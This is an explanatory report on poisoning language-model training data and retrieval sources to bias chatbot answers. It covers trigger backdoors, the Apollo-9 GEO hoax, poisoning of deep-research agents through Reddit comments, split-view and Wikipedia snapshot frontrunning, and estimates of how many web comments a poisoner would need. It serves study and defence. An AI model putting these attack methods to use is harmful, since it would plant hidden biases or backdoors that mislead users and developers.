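# Poisoning a Language Model's Training Data to Bias Its Answers: What It Takes and Who Would Try

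## How training data shapes a model's answers, and what a poisoner must achieve

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it from web pages that anyone can publish or edit. Someone who gets suitable text into the training data may be able to bias the answers other people receive in favour of a brand or a government, or toward a false claim.

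Data poisoning is older than chatbots. Spam filters were an early target because they learn from incoming mail, much of which spammers write. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov attacked the training data of support vector machines, then a standard kind of classifier. Attacks on language models followed around 2020, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the targets were small by current standards. Because training a large model from scratch is so expensive, later experimenters mostly poisoned the cheaper final stages. Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned the first stage and followed the effect through to a finished chatbot.

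### Three routes from a web page to an answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether Citroën or Renault cars are more reliable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) used this pair of brands in its experiments. Text written by strangers can influence the reply during pretraining, during post-training, or when the user asks the question.

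In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of mostly web text. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This adjustment does not depend on whether the text is true. If sentences that call Citroën the more reliable brand are common in the text, that continuation becomes more probable, whether mechanics or marketers wrote them. Developers build many training sets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection, according to Graf and colleagues.

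Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given the car question, it might answer, or it might add three more questions as if continuing a forum page. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, and later steps use human or machine preferences and rewards to favour some replies over others. These steps largely determine how the assistant replies, such as whether it picks a brand or lists the strengths of both, but an example answer that praises Citroën can also teach it to prefer Citroën.

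Few outsiders can reach post-training data, which developers often check by hand. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, suggest that an attacker might poison it through the outside contractors who supply some of it, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web. The model's builder can also be the attacker. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, consider someone who deliberately fine-tunes a biased model and then offers it on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face.

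Retrieval does not change the model. The assistant fetches documents, usually through a web search, and puts them into the model's input before it answers. A page that criticizes Renault affects an answer only when the search returns it, and its influence ends when the page disappears. Anyone who changes an answer through text in the input carries out a prompt-level attack. Such attacks have led chatbots to recommend a fake wristband, and misleading pages can do similar damage even when no one is attacking the assistant. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) cites a case from November 2020, when Amazon opened an inquiry because its voice assistant Alexa had given antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers from misleading online sources.

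An assistant's reply rarely shows whether a false story, such as one about Renault, came from its training data or from a web page it opened seconds earlier. Anyone who wants to show that a propaganda campaign poisoned a model's training data has to rule out the web page as the source.

### Backdoors and untriggered bias

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a string of characters or a context. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a toy example in which a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, the experimenters put the phrase "Quartz ledger" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima when a user proposes Quito as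 the capital of Peru, but it agrees with Quito if the phrase comes before the question.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered questions on which the model follows the wrong suggestion, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor does not change clean accuracy, which is about 88% in this case, so the model looks normal to testers who do not know the trigger phrase.

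An untriggered bias affects every user who asks about the subject. Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried were backdoors. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, made models favour one product over another, or get a factual comparison wrong, for anybody who asked. The distinction between backdoors and untriggered biases is not always clear, because Das and colleagues study backdoors whose trigger is a topic, such as a politician. A bias triggered by any mention of Renault looks to the user much like an untriggered one. Das and colleagues also found that hostility was easier to plant than praise, even for an attacker with full control of the fine-tuning.

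For somebody who wants to sell cars, a secret phrase is of little use, since customers will not type it. Untriggered bias is the natural goal. It is also the harder one, because of everything else that people have written about cars. Let *p* be the number of poisoned passages in which a given context leads to the attacker's continuation, and *c* the number of other passages in which the same context leads elsewhere. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies of its training text would give the attacker's continuation the probability

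*p* / (*p* + *c*).

A rare trigger appears only in the poisoned text, so *c* is zero and the fraction equals 1, however large the corpus is. When the topic is the reliability of Citroën and Renault, *c* includes decades of reviews, forum arguments and breakdown statistics, and it grows with the corpus. Real models follow the formula only loosely, because they generalise from related text and may learn nothing from a handful of poisoned passages.

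Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text that consisted only of true and false statements about well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share that was false. With 10% of the statements false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. These shares of false statements are measured within the text on the chosen facts. An outsider could hardly write half of all the text about a famous car brand, though it might be easy for an obscure one.

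A defender also can't assume that a model will favor the truth when true and false claims appear equally often in its training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main series put 59% of the probability on the correct solution and 41% on the possible wrong ones. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, which amounts to no preference for it. A coordinated campaign resembles the single false rule more than the random errors. However, results from arithmetic may not apply to car reviews, and models did prefer the correct solution when the errors followed one other consistent rule that Krestnikov tried.

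Clean text can help teach a model a backdoor, although it works against a bias. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned fine-tuning examples could fail to teach a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear what the odd behaviour depends on, and the clean ones show that it depends on the trigger.

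Something similar may happen in post-training. Clean example answers hardly ever contain the trigger, so the model has little occasion to unlearn its response to it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in pretraining alone and found that it still worked after clean post-training, with a stronger effect in larger models. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that a brand preference with no trigger shrank in post-training, most of all in their larger models. But a trigger does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive. One of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but no measurable trace of that compliance remained after ordinary safety training, which trains models to refuse such requests.

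### Poisoning rate and absolute count

Researchers measure the amount of poison in two ways, and a result can look more or less alarming depending on which they use. The poisoning rate is the share of all training text that is poisoned. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a rate of 0.1% of tokens, or a billion poisoned tokens per trillion. The absolute count is the number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much other training text there is.

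The gap between the two widens as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. Several of the experiments use about 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb meant to produce the best model for a given amount of computing. It is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model that made it famous. Under this rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. The 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's. If an attack needed a constant percentage of the training data, the attacker would have to write more than 20 times as much to poison the larger model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a partner in that study, calls the usual percentages unrealistic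 because, for a large model, they imply volumes of poison that would probably never exist.

So for a rare trigger, the count is the better guide. But Souly and colleagues tested only triggered behaviours, and a constant count may not hold for a claim about Renault. Poison about Renault competes with other text about Renault, so what matters is its share of that text, which neither the overall rate nor the count gives. The exception is a data void, a subject with so little reliable text that a few poor sources dominate. The name of a brand that nobody has written about should behave much like a trigger, because *c* is again close to zero.

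A poisoning rate also needs a unit, such as documents or tokens. The planted web comments that Graf and colleagues simulated average about 38 words, on pages that may contain thousands. If 0.1% of the documents in a corpus carry such a comment, far less than 0.1% of its tokens are poisoned.

Researchers follow the 20-token rule partly to save computation. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 14 per parameter for their largest model and only 5% of the full training run they were imitating. Commercial developers often go far past 20, since a small model trained for longer is cheap to run. These experiments leave largely open how much the additional clean text would weaken a planted preference.

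### Four conditions, and why the chances multiply

For poisoning through pretraining to work, the poisoned text must enter the training set, the model must learn from it, and the effect must survive post-training and appear in answers that users see.

Graf and colleagues work with the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final training set. They split it into the chances that an outsider can post on the page, that the post survives crawling and text extraction, and that the page then passes the developers' filters for poor text. Anthropic regards getting text into the training set as the attacker's main limit, more than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page longer.

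Competing text affects whether a model learns a planted claim and whether the claim survives. Whether users see the claim in the model's answers is a separate question, which many experimenters don't test. They compare the probabilities that a model gives to two prepared answers, which users never see. Tian and Rizoiu went further. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, a thousand for each false fact, and then had the models play a guessing game that never appeared in training. In the game, a board shows eight cities and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, allowing for one mistake.

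In direct tests, the models rated the false capital above the true one in 96–100% of cases. In the game, however, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements. Much of the damage was also useless to an attacker. Gemma-2-9B fell from 88% to 62% correct, but most of its additional errors were cities that nobody had promoted.

Conversely, a narrow test can miss a falsehood that users do encounter. Tian and Rizoiu trained another model on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that reported more than 180 arrests for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires said people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of those 15 answered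 prompts that never mentioned arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight. The dose was heavy, at 1.76% of the training tokens.

Each condition depends on the ones before it, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. In an invented example, a campaign to promote Citroën has a 50% chance of getting enough text into the training set. The model then has a 40% chance of learning the preference, the preference has a 30% chance of surviving post-training, and a surviving preference has a 50% chance of showing in real answers. The campaign's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%, even though every step has at least a 30% chance. An insider who writes the post-training examples skips the first step and mostly avoids the third. If the other two figures stay the same, the insider's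 chance is about 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. In practice, a preference may also survive at a fraction of its strength. An attacker who works through retrieval avoids the training steps and needs only a page that the assistant finds and repeats.

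## A fake wristband recommended by chatbots: the cheaper attack through the prompt

On 15 March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV featured a fictitious smart wristband, the Apollo-9, on its annual consumer-rights programme, the 315 Gala. An industry insider had invented it to show CCTV's reporters how firms get their clients' products into chatbots' answers. The firms call this work generative engine optimisation (GEO). They are paid to influence chatbot answers, much as search engine optimisation firms are paid to influence search rankings. GEO includes honest work, such as publishing accurate product information where assistants will find it, as well as paying for invented reviews.

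The insider bought a program called Liqing GEO on a shopping site, for 39.9 yuan (about $5) according to the blogger aritang. He typed in a description of the wristband, with invented features such as "quantum entanglement sensing", and the program wrote more than ten articles and posted them through accounts he had already set up. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, a news site's copy of CCTV's own account, describes two tests. In the first, the insider posted two articles, waited two hours and asked one chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. It presented the invented features as real and recommended the wristband to older users and health enthusiasts. Its source was an article he had posted that morning. In the second, he posted eleven articles posing as reviews and rankings over three days, then asked chatbots to recommend a smart health wristband, without naming a product. Two chatbots put the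 Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

Press accounts often merge the two tests, which is why they disagree about how quickly the models recommended the wristband. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, writes that two models did so within hours of more than a dozen articles going up, while Caixin Global reports that it took days. The accounts also disagree about the number of articles. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) adds the eleven articles to the first two, for a total of thirteen, while aritang counts eleven in all.

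The two-hour figure is for the easier question, which asked about the Apollo-9 by name. Nobody else had written about a wristband with that name, so it was a data void, and a search for it could return little except the insider's articles. The general question about wristbands was harder because real products have plenty of genuine reviews. CCTV did not name the chatbots or say how many left out the Apollo-9, so its demonstration proves that the attack can work but not how often it does.

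### Why this was retrieval

The trick worked through web search rather than training data, although Chinese media called it "AI poisoning" and much of the English-language press called it data poisoning. Two hours is too short for a developer to collect web pages, train a large model on them and release it. The chatbot had also used that morning's article, which it could only have found by searching.

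The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, but within the week most chatbots were describing the Apollo-9 as fake. According to aritang, the chatbots were now finding news coverage of the hoax, which had become the main material on the subject. Developers may also have intervened by hand. Neither explanation requires a new model. The correction did not extend to other products. aritang adds that a video maker repeated the trick with a different invented product the day after the broadcast, and it worked again.

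The sellers' routine is also consistent with retrieval. The head of one GEO firm told CCTV that the chatbots' algorithms change every week, so he has to keep publishing articles to maintain a client's position. If the preference were stored in a model's parameters, he would not need to renew it every week.

Some Chinese specialists did distinguish problems that arise while a model learns from problems that arise while it gathers material for an answer. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, does so in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), where he compares the GEO trick to giving the model a reference room full of doctored material. Caixin Global's AI-written summary of its own article mixes the two. It explains that the attack works through retrieval, then cites as confirmation Anthropic's result that 250 documents can distort a model. That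 result is about backdoors and doesn't show how many articles it takes to get a wristband into a search-based answer.

### A hot-dog contest and a Reddit comment

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain had got a similar result with a single page. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself first, and cited a South Dakota championship that had never taken place. Within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported the stunt under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but a day is also too short for a model to have been trained on the page.

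These answers also changed back. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* found that Google's AI summary no longer credited any journalist with the title, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story fake and linked to Germain's page. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider had meanwhile published a rival page that ranked her first, but it failed. Germain attributes the failure to his claim appearing on more pages by then, including his own BBC article, even though he wrote there that the claim was false.

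The best source on success rates is a simulation by three Cornell Tech researchers, described in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). They tested three open-source research agents, which run many web searches for one question and then write a report with citations. The researchers asked the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants. For most topics, the agents kept returning to a few pages that anyone can add to, many of them Reddit threads. The researchers intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the excerpt from one of these pages, so they posted nothing on the live web.

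The attack succeeds if the altered page reaches the agent and the report then names the product. With the agent Co-STORM, the page arrived in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the product in 50.6% of those, so the attack succeeded in 31% of all runs (0.606 × 0.506). The success rate was 37% for STORM and 22% for OmniThink, the other two agents. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and a longer planted passage made up at most 4% of the text they retrieved. Their reports still named the product in 30–53% of the runs in which the passage reached them.

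Results varied greatly by topic. When the planted text reached STORM, its reports always named an invented roadside-assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. In a separate run of 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of Co-STORM's reports named an invented compound. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran that test after moderators of supplement forums said real promoters were already using this tactic.

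The agents in these tests all wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. Attacking commercial agents would have required posting false claims on real websites, so the researchers counted those agents' citations instead. User-written pages supplied 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in those from OpenAI's equivalent, so a planted Reddit comment would probably have a much better chance of being cited by Gemini.

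Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week*, describes a test on the live web. Researchers posted about a concept they had invented, and four search tools cited it within a week, while their posts on other topics mostly had no effect. An attacker can evidently fill a data void quickly, but displacing existing information is harder.

### Prices, market and regulators

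The insider needed only a cheap program, but most clients hire a firm. In *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, Lv cites one that charged 3,600 yuan ($522) a quarter for one keyword and promised to place the client in several models' recommendations within seven working days. China Media Project reports that after the broadcast, the news outlet Sixth Tone found three-month subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan. Caixin Global reports that listed companies pay about 50,000 yuan a quarter to influence how chatbots answer investors' questions about their earnings.

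Estimates of the market differ too much for any to be reliable. The research firm iiMedia, whose figures Lv cites, puts the Chinese GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, 67% more than the year before, and the world market at $11.3 billion. Caixin Global cites another firm's forecast of $7.3 billion for 2031, which is less than iiMedia's world figure for 2025. The two firms must be counting different things, and neither total separates honest work from invented reviews.

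China had no rules specifically for GEO when the programme aired, but its Advertising Law required that consumers be able to recognise advertisements, and its competition law prohibited misleading promotion. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a note for advertising lawyers, argues that these laws already cover much of the trade, and adds that the 315 Gala has often preceded enforcement campaigns. By June, the national internet regulator had made "AI data poisoning" a priority target in a campaign against abuses of AI, according to Beijing Youth Daily. The newspaper also found that the trade had continued, partly under new names such as "source management", and that the programme had made more people aware of it.

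In October 2026 Pentzek, in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, described new Chinese standards for the GEO industry. The standards cover contracts, pricing and manipulation, but they are voluntary. The same month DeepSeek announced that its search service would filter out GEO manipulation. The columnist Xun Kong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, points out that announcing a filter does not mean it can recognise every manipulation.

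### The two attacks compared

The table compares a prompt-level attack through web pages with poisoning through pretraining.

| | Prompt-level attack | Poisoning through pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before any effect | Hours or days | Until the release of a newly trained model, usually months |
| Testing and correction | Repeated, on the real assistant | Only on stand-ins until the release |
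| Certainty of inclusion | Uncertain, but the attacker can check | Uncertain, and usually impossible to check |
| Choice of target | Assistants that search | Any model trained on the text |
| Cost | Low, but recurring | Cheap text, but a high risk of failure |
| Persistence | While searches return the page | Up to the life of the model |
| Removal | Delete, block or outrank the page | Correct or retrain the model |
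| Visibility to the user | Often a link to the source | No source to show |

Delay hurts an attacker most by preventing trial and error, which an attack through the prompt allows. An industry representative told Beijing Youth Daily that a GEO firm asks the chatbots about a client's product before it starts and again afterwards, and considers the basic job done once the brand appears. It then keeps testing and adjusting. Germain did the same when some chatbots said his article might be a joke. He added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to treat it more seriously.

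A poisoner sees no result until the developer releases the model, and by then it is too late to change the training text. The poisoner can test the attack on a smaller model first, but the result can mislead. The brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded most in their larger models, so a test on a small model would have overstated the attack's effect.

Neither route guarantees that the attacker's text reaches the model. In the Cornell simulation, the altered page reached the agent in 57–76% of runs, even though the researchers had picked the page that each agent retrieved most often for the topic. A real attacker would probably do worse, because the simulation left out moderators, who might delete the comment, and the time a search engine takes to index it. But an attacker can at least run the search to check whether the altered page comes up. Developers of commercial models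 seldom publish their training data, so a poisoner whose campaign fails cannot tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter removed it, or training on it had no effect.

With either attack, the attacker has little control over which models it affects. Germain's page influenced Google and ChatGPT but not Claude. In the Cornell study, STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring community pages, so one comment could have reached both agents. Text in a public crawl likewise reaches every developer who uses that crawl. Poisoning has the clear advantage that it can affect a model that answers without searching, which may be reason enough for some attackers to prefer it.

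The costs are harder to compare because a GEO client pays every quarter, while a poisoner pays once for a campaign that may fail. At 3,600 yuan a quarter, three years of GEO for one keyword costs 43,200 yuan, or about $6,300. Writing a few hundred documents for a poisoning campaign costs little. But if each campaign has only a 3% chance of success, as in the invented Citroën example, the attacker must pay for about 33 campaigns, on average, to get one success. Each failure may also take months to discover, whereas a GEO client can see within days that the product isn't appearing, and can change the articles or hire someone else.

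The advantage of successful poisoning is that it persists. The Apollo-9 and hot-dog answers changed soon after journalists exposed the hoaxes. A preference in the model's parameters would remain after the hoax was exposed and the original page deleted, and could last until the developer corrected or retired the model. But the preference would first have to survive post-training, and an assistant that searched before answering might find reports of the hoax and follow those instead of what it had learned.

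Removing a planted web page is easier than retraining a model, but the competition-law scholars Chen and Zhu (2026) warn in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that reposts and cached copies can keep a false claim in circulation after its publisher deletes the original. Developers can also exclude whole classes of sites. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight platforms of user-written content, the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although they doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand experience. Finer filtering is difficult because a planted recommendation can look just like an honest one. Zhang told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that a moderator can hardly forbid people to recommend a restaurant.

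A developer has to notice a trained-in preference before removing it, and no web page points to it. They can then train the model against the preference, or find the text that caused it and retrain without that text. Deleting the source page from the web helps only models that have not yet been trained on it.

Users have a better chance of noticing a prompt-level attack, because assistants that search often link to their sources. Anyone who followed the link to Germain's website would have seen who wrote the ranking. But Germain says that few people click, and that the linked page sometimes does not contain the claim. The links still help investigators. CCTV could match the chatbot's answer to one article from that morning, which nobody can do for a preference that a model absorbed from billions of pages.

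A campaign can also use both routes, even unintentionally. Articles written for today's searches stay on the web, where crawlers may collect them for later training sets. Lian describes a loop in which models retrieve machine-written promotion and later models train on it, until copies of a single claim look like agreement among many sources. A GEO client may therefore get a small chance of poisoning a future model at no extra charge. This overlap also makes it harder to trace the influence of a campaign such as the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites.

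## Getting text into the training set: expired domains, Wikipedia edits and web comments

An outsider without access to the developer's files can poison pretraining only through text on the web, such as pages on a site they own, edits to Wikipedia, or comments under other people's articles. They cannot choose which pages crawlers fetch or when, and the developer's software discards most of the fetched pages.

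Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could simply place examples in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get them there, both of which depend on knowing in advance which pages a dataset will include.

### Lapsed domains

Some large datasets are only lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, pairs the web addresses of about 400 million images with captions. Its publishers distribute the list instead of the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so anyone who wants the dataset has to download each image from its original address, perhaps years later. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, somebody else can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person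 who compiled the list and the person who downloads the images see different things.

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total. To find out whether people still downloaded the older lists, Carlini and colleagues bought several lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and answered every request with an error message. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

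They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, such as a domain that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single match, a domain that a speculator was using to show advertisements. They also checked several thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

This attack would do little to change a chatbot's answers about Renault, because the attacker can swap the picture but not the caption, which is part of the list. The second attack changes text.

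### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would seldom end up in a snapshot. But in 2022 the snapshots of English Wikipedia started on known dates and took nearly a day to complete. The software copied the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. In an attack they call frontrunning, someone makes an edit shortly before that moment, and it stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it an hour later.

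"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested this attack without editing Wikipedia. From 18 months of edit history, it estimated that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. It then calculated, for each article, whether a well-timed edit would arrive before the snapshot and how likely it was to last until then. Averaged over all articles, the chance of an edit getting into the snapshot was 6.5%.

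This figure is the success rate of a single edit, though later authors often describe it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could alter. To alter 6.5% of the articles, an attacker would have to vandalise every article within about a day, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would probably prevent that. They also chose the best timing with hindsight, but they made pessimistic assumptions about the snapshot times and allowed only one attempt per article. An attacker who cared about a single article could try again after each reversion. Of 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with success rates of up to 25.3%.

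Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% figure to argue that the 0.1% poisoning rate in their pretraining experiments was realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their training data, so they estimated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone. This estimate assumes the attacker edits every article, and it counts the whole of each altered article as poison. It also depends heavily on the dataset. In Dolma 3, the newer open collection, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%.

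### Repairs since 2023

The remedy for lapsed domains is to include a cryptographic hash of each original image in the list. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The downloading program can then discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the researchers also added an optional check to the most popular downloading program.

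The check remains optional because enforcing it would discard too much data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. An image's hash changes whether an attacker replaces the image or the site's owner merely resizes it. A developer who enforced the check would therefore lose two-thirds of the dataset. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

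For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and then applying the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. They estimated that a delay of a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. It is unclear whether Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has done either. A task record from its engineers, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), describes a new export system and a cut from two snapshots a month to one, which gives an attacker fewer chances. But the file of current articles still comes from the old system, and the record mentions neither a random order nor a delay for review.

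In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries published guidance on protecting training data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) describes both attacks as still "viable threats" and recommends much the same repairs. These repairs don't work for Common Crawl, the archive behind most pretraining text, because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to revert a bad change, and a legitimate page may change completely from one month to the next. The guidance calls filtering such data "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that cannot check web-crawled data to avoid it for now.

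### The odds for a web comment

Common Crawl is harder to protect than a list of links, but it is also harder to aim at. An attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will use can post on many and hope that some get through. Graf and colleagues estimated how many would. Their inclusion probability is the product of three chances:

*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters)

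For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%.

For the second, they replaced real comments in the stored pages with poisoned ones and ran a program that reduces a web page to plain text. Such programs try to keep the main content and discard clutter such as menus, and some also discard comments. This one kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

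The pages then went through Dolma 3's filters. The first filters, a list of blocked sites and simple rules on features such as length, repetition and the proportion of symbols, passed 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a check that the text was English. A classifier that scores writing quality then accepted 47.1% of the English pages. Together the filters let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, of the pages. Starting from a million crawled pages, the numbers fall as follows:

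| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes English check | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The inclusion probability is therefore about 0.13%. The poison causes little of the loss. When Graf and colleagues kept the original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of the poisoned versions, a difference they do not consider significant. The filters assess whole pages, and a 38-word comment hardly changes the score of a long article.

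### How many comments an attacker would need

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus at these odds, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Most of those attempts would take almost no effort, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments and the attacker could skip them, leaving only about 6,300 comments to post.

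In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account. This proportion is only a rough guide, because the totals in that count do not match their main sample. If the attacker used only pages that required no account, and these passed the filters as often as the others, the number of pages to try would rise to about 800,000.

The comparison with 250 documents also makes the attack look easier than it is, because those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens and a planted comment has about 50. To match the documents' total of 420,000 tokens, an attacker would need to get about 8,400 comments into the training set, which would take more than six million attempts.

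A brand preference would probably need far more. Graf and colleagues trained one into their models by poisoning as little as 0.001% of tokens. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, that is ten million tokens, or 200,000 comments. To get that many included, the attacker would have to post about five million. That would be a large spam operation, but spammers have run large operations before.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. But an attacker could reach 0.13% only by posting on every page that takes comments, which would mean 34 million comments in a crawl of a billion pages. The two percentages are also hard to compare, because the first is a share of the pages before filtering and the second is a share of the finished collection. The filters remove most pages of every kind, so the 1.3 million poisoned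 pages that remained would make up more than 0.13% of the filtered collection.

### What the estimate leaves out

To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on private test sites, where they confirmed that a posted comment appears in the extracted text. The 3.4% figure is the share of pages where their software detected comments. An attacker's comment would appear and stay on fewer pages, because many sites have spam filters, moderators or protection against automated posting that a stored copy of the page doesn't reveal. The sample also consisted of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, while a real attacker would have to wait for the crawler to come back, and it might not. For both reasons, the true probability is lower than 0.13%. However, Common Crawl makes a new crawl about once a month, so a comment that stays online for years may get several chances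 to be collected.

The filters are another uncertainty, since Graf and colleagues tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One of these, Poison Fountain, supplies websites with text and code that contain deliberate errors. When the researchers ran its text through reconstructions of three public pipelines, 50.8% passed C4, 13.0% passed FineWeb, and 0.1% passed DCLM. The large AI companies keep their filters private, so the chance of passing them could be well above or below the 5.5% for Dolma 3.

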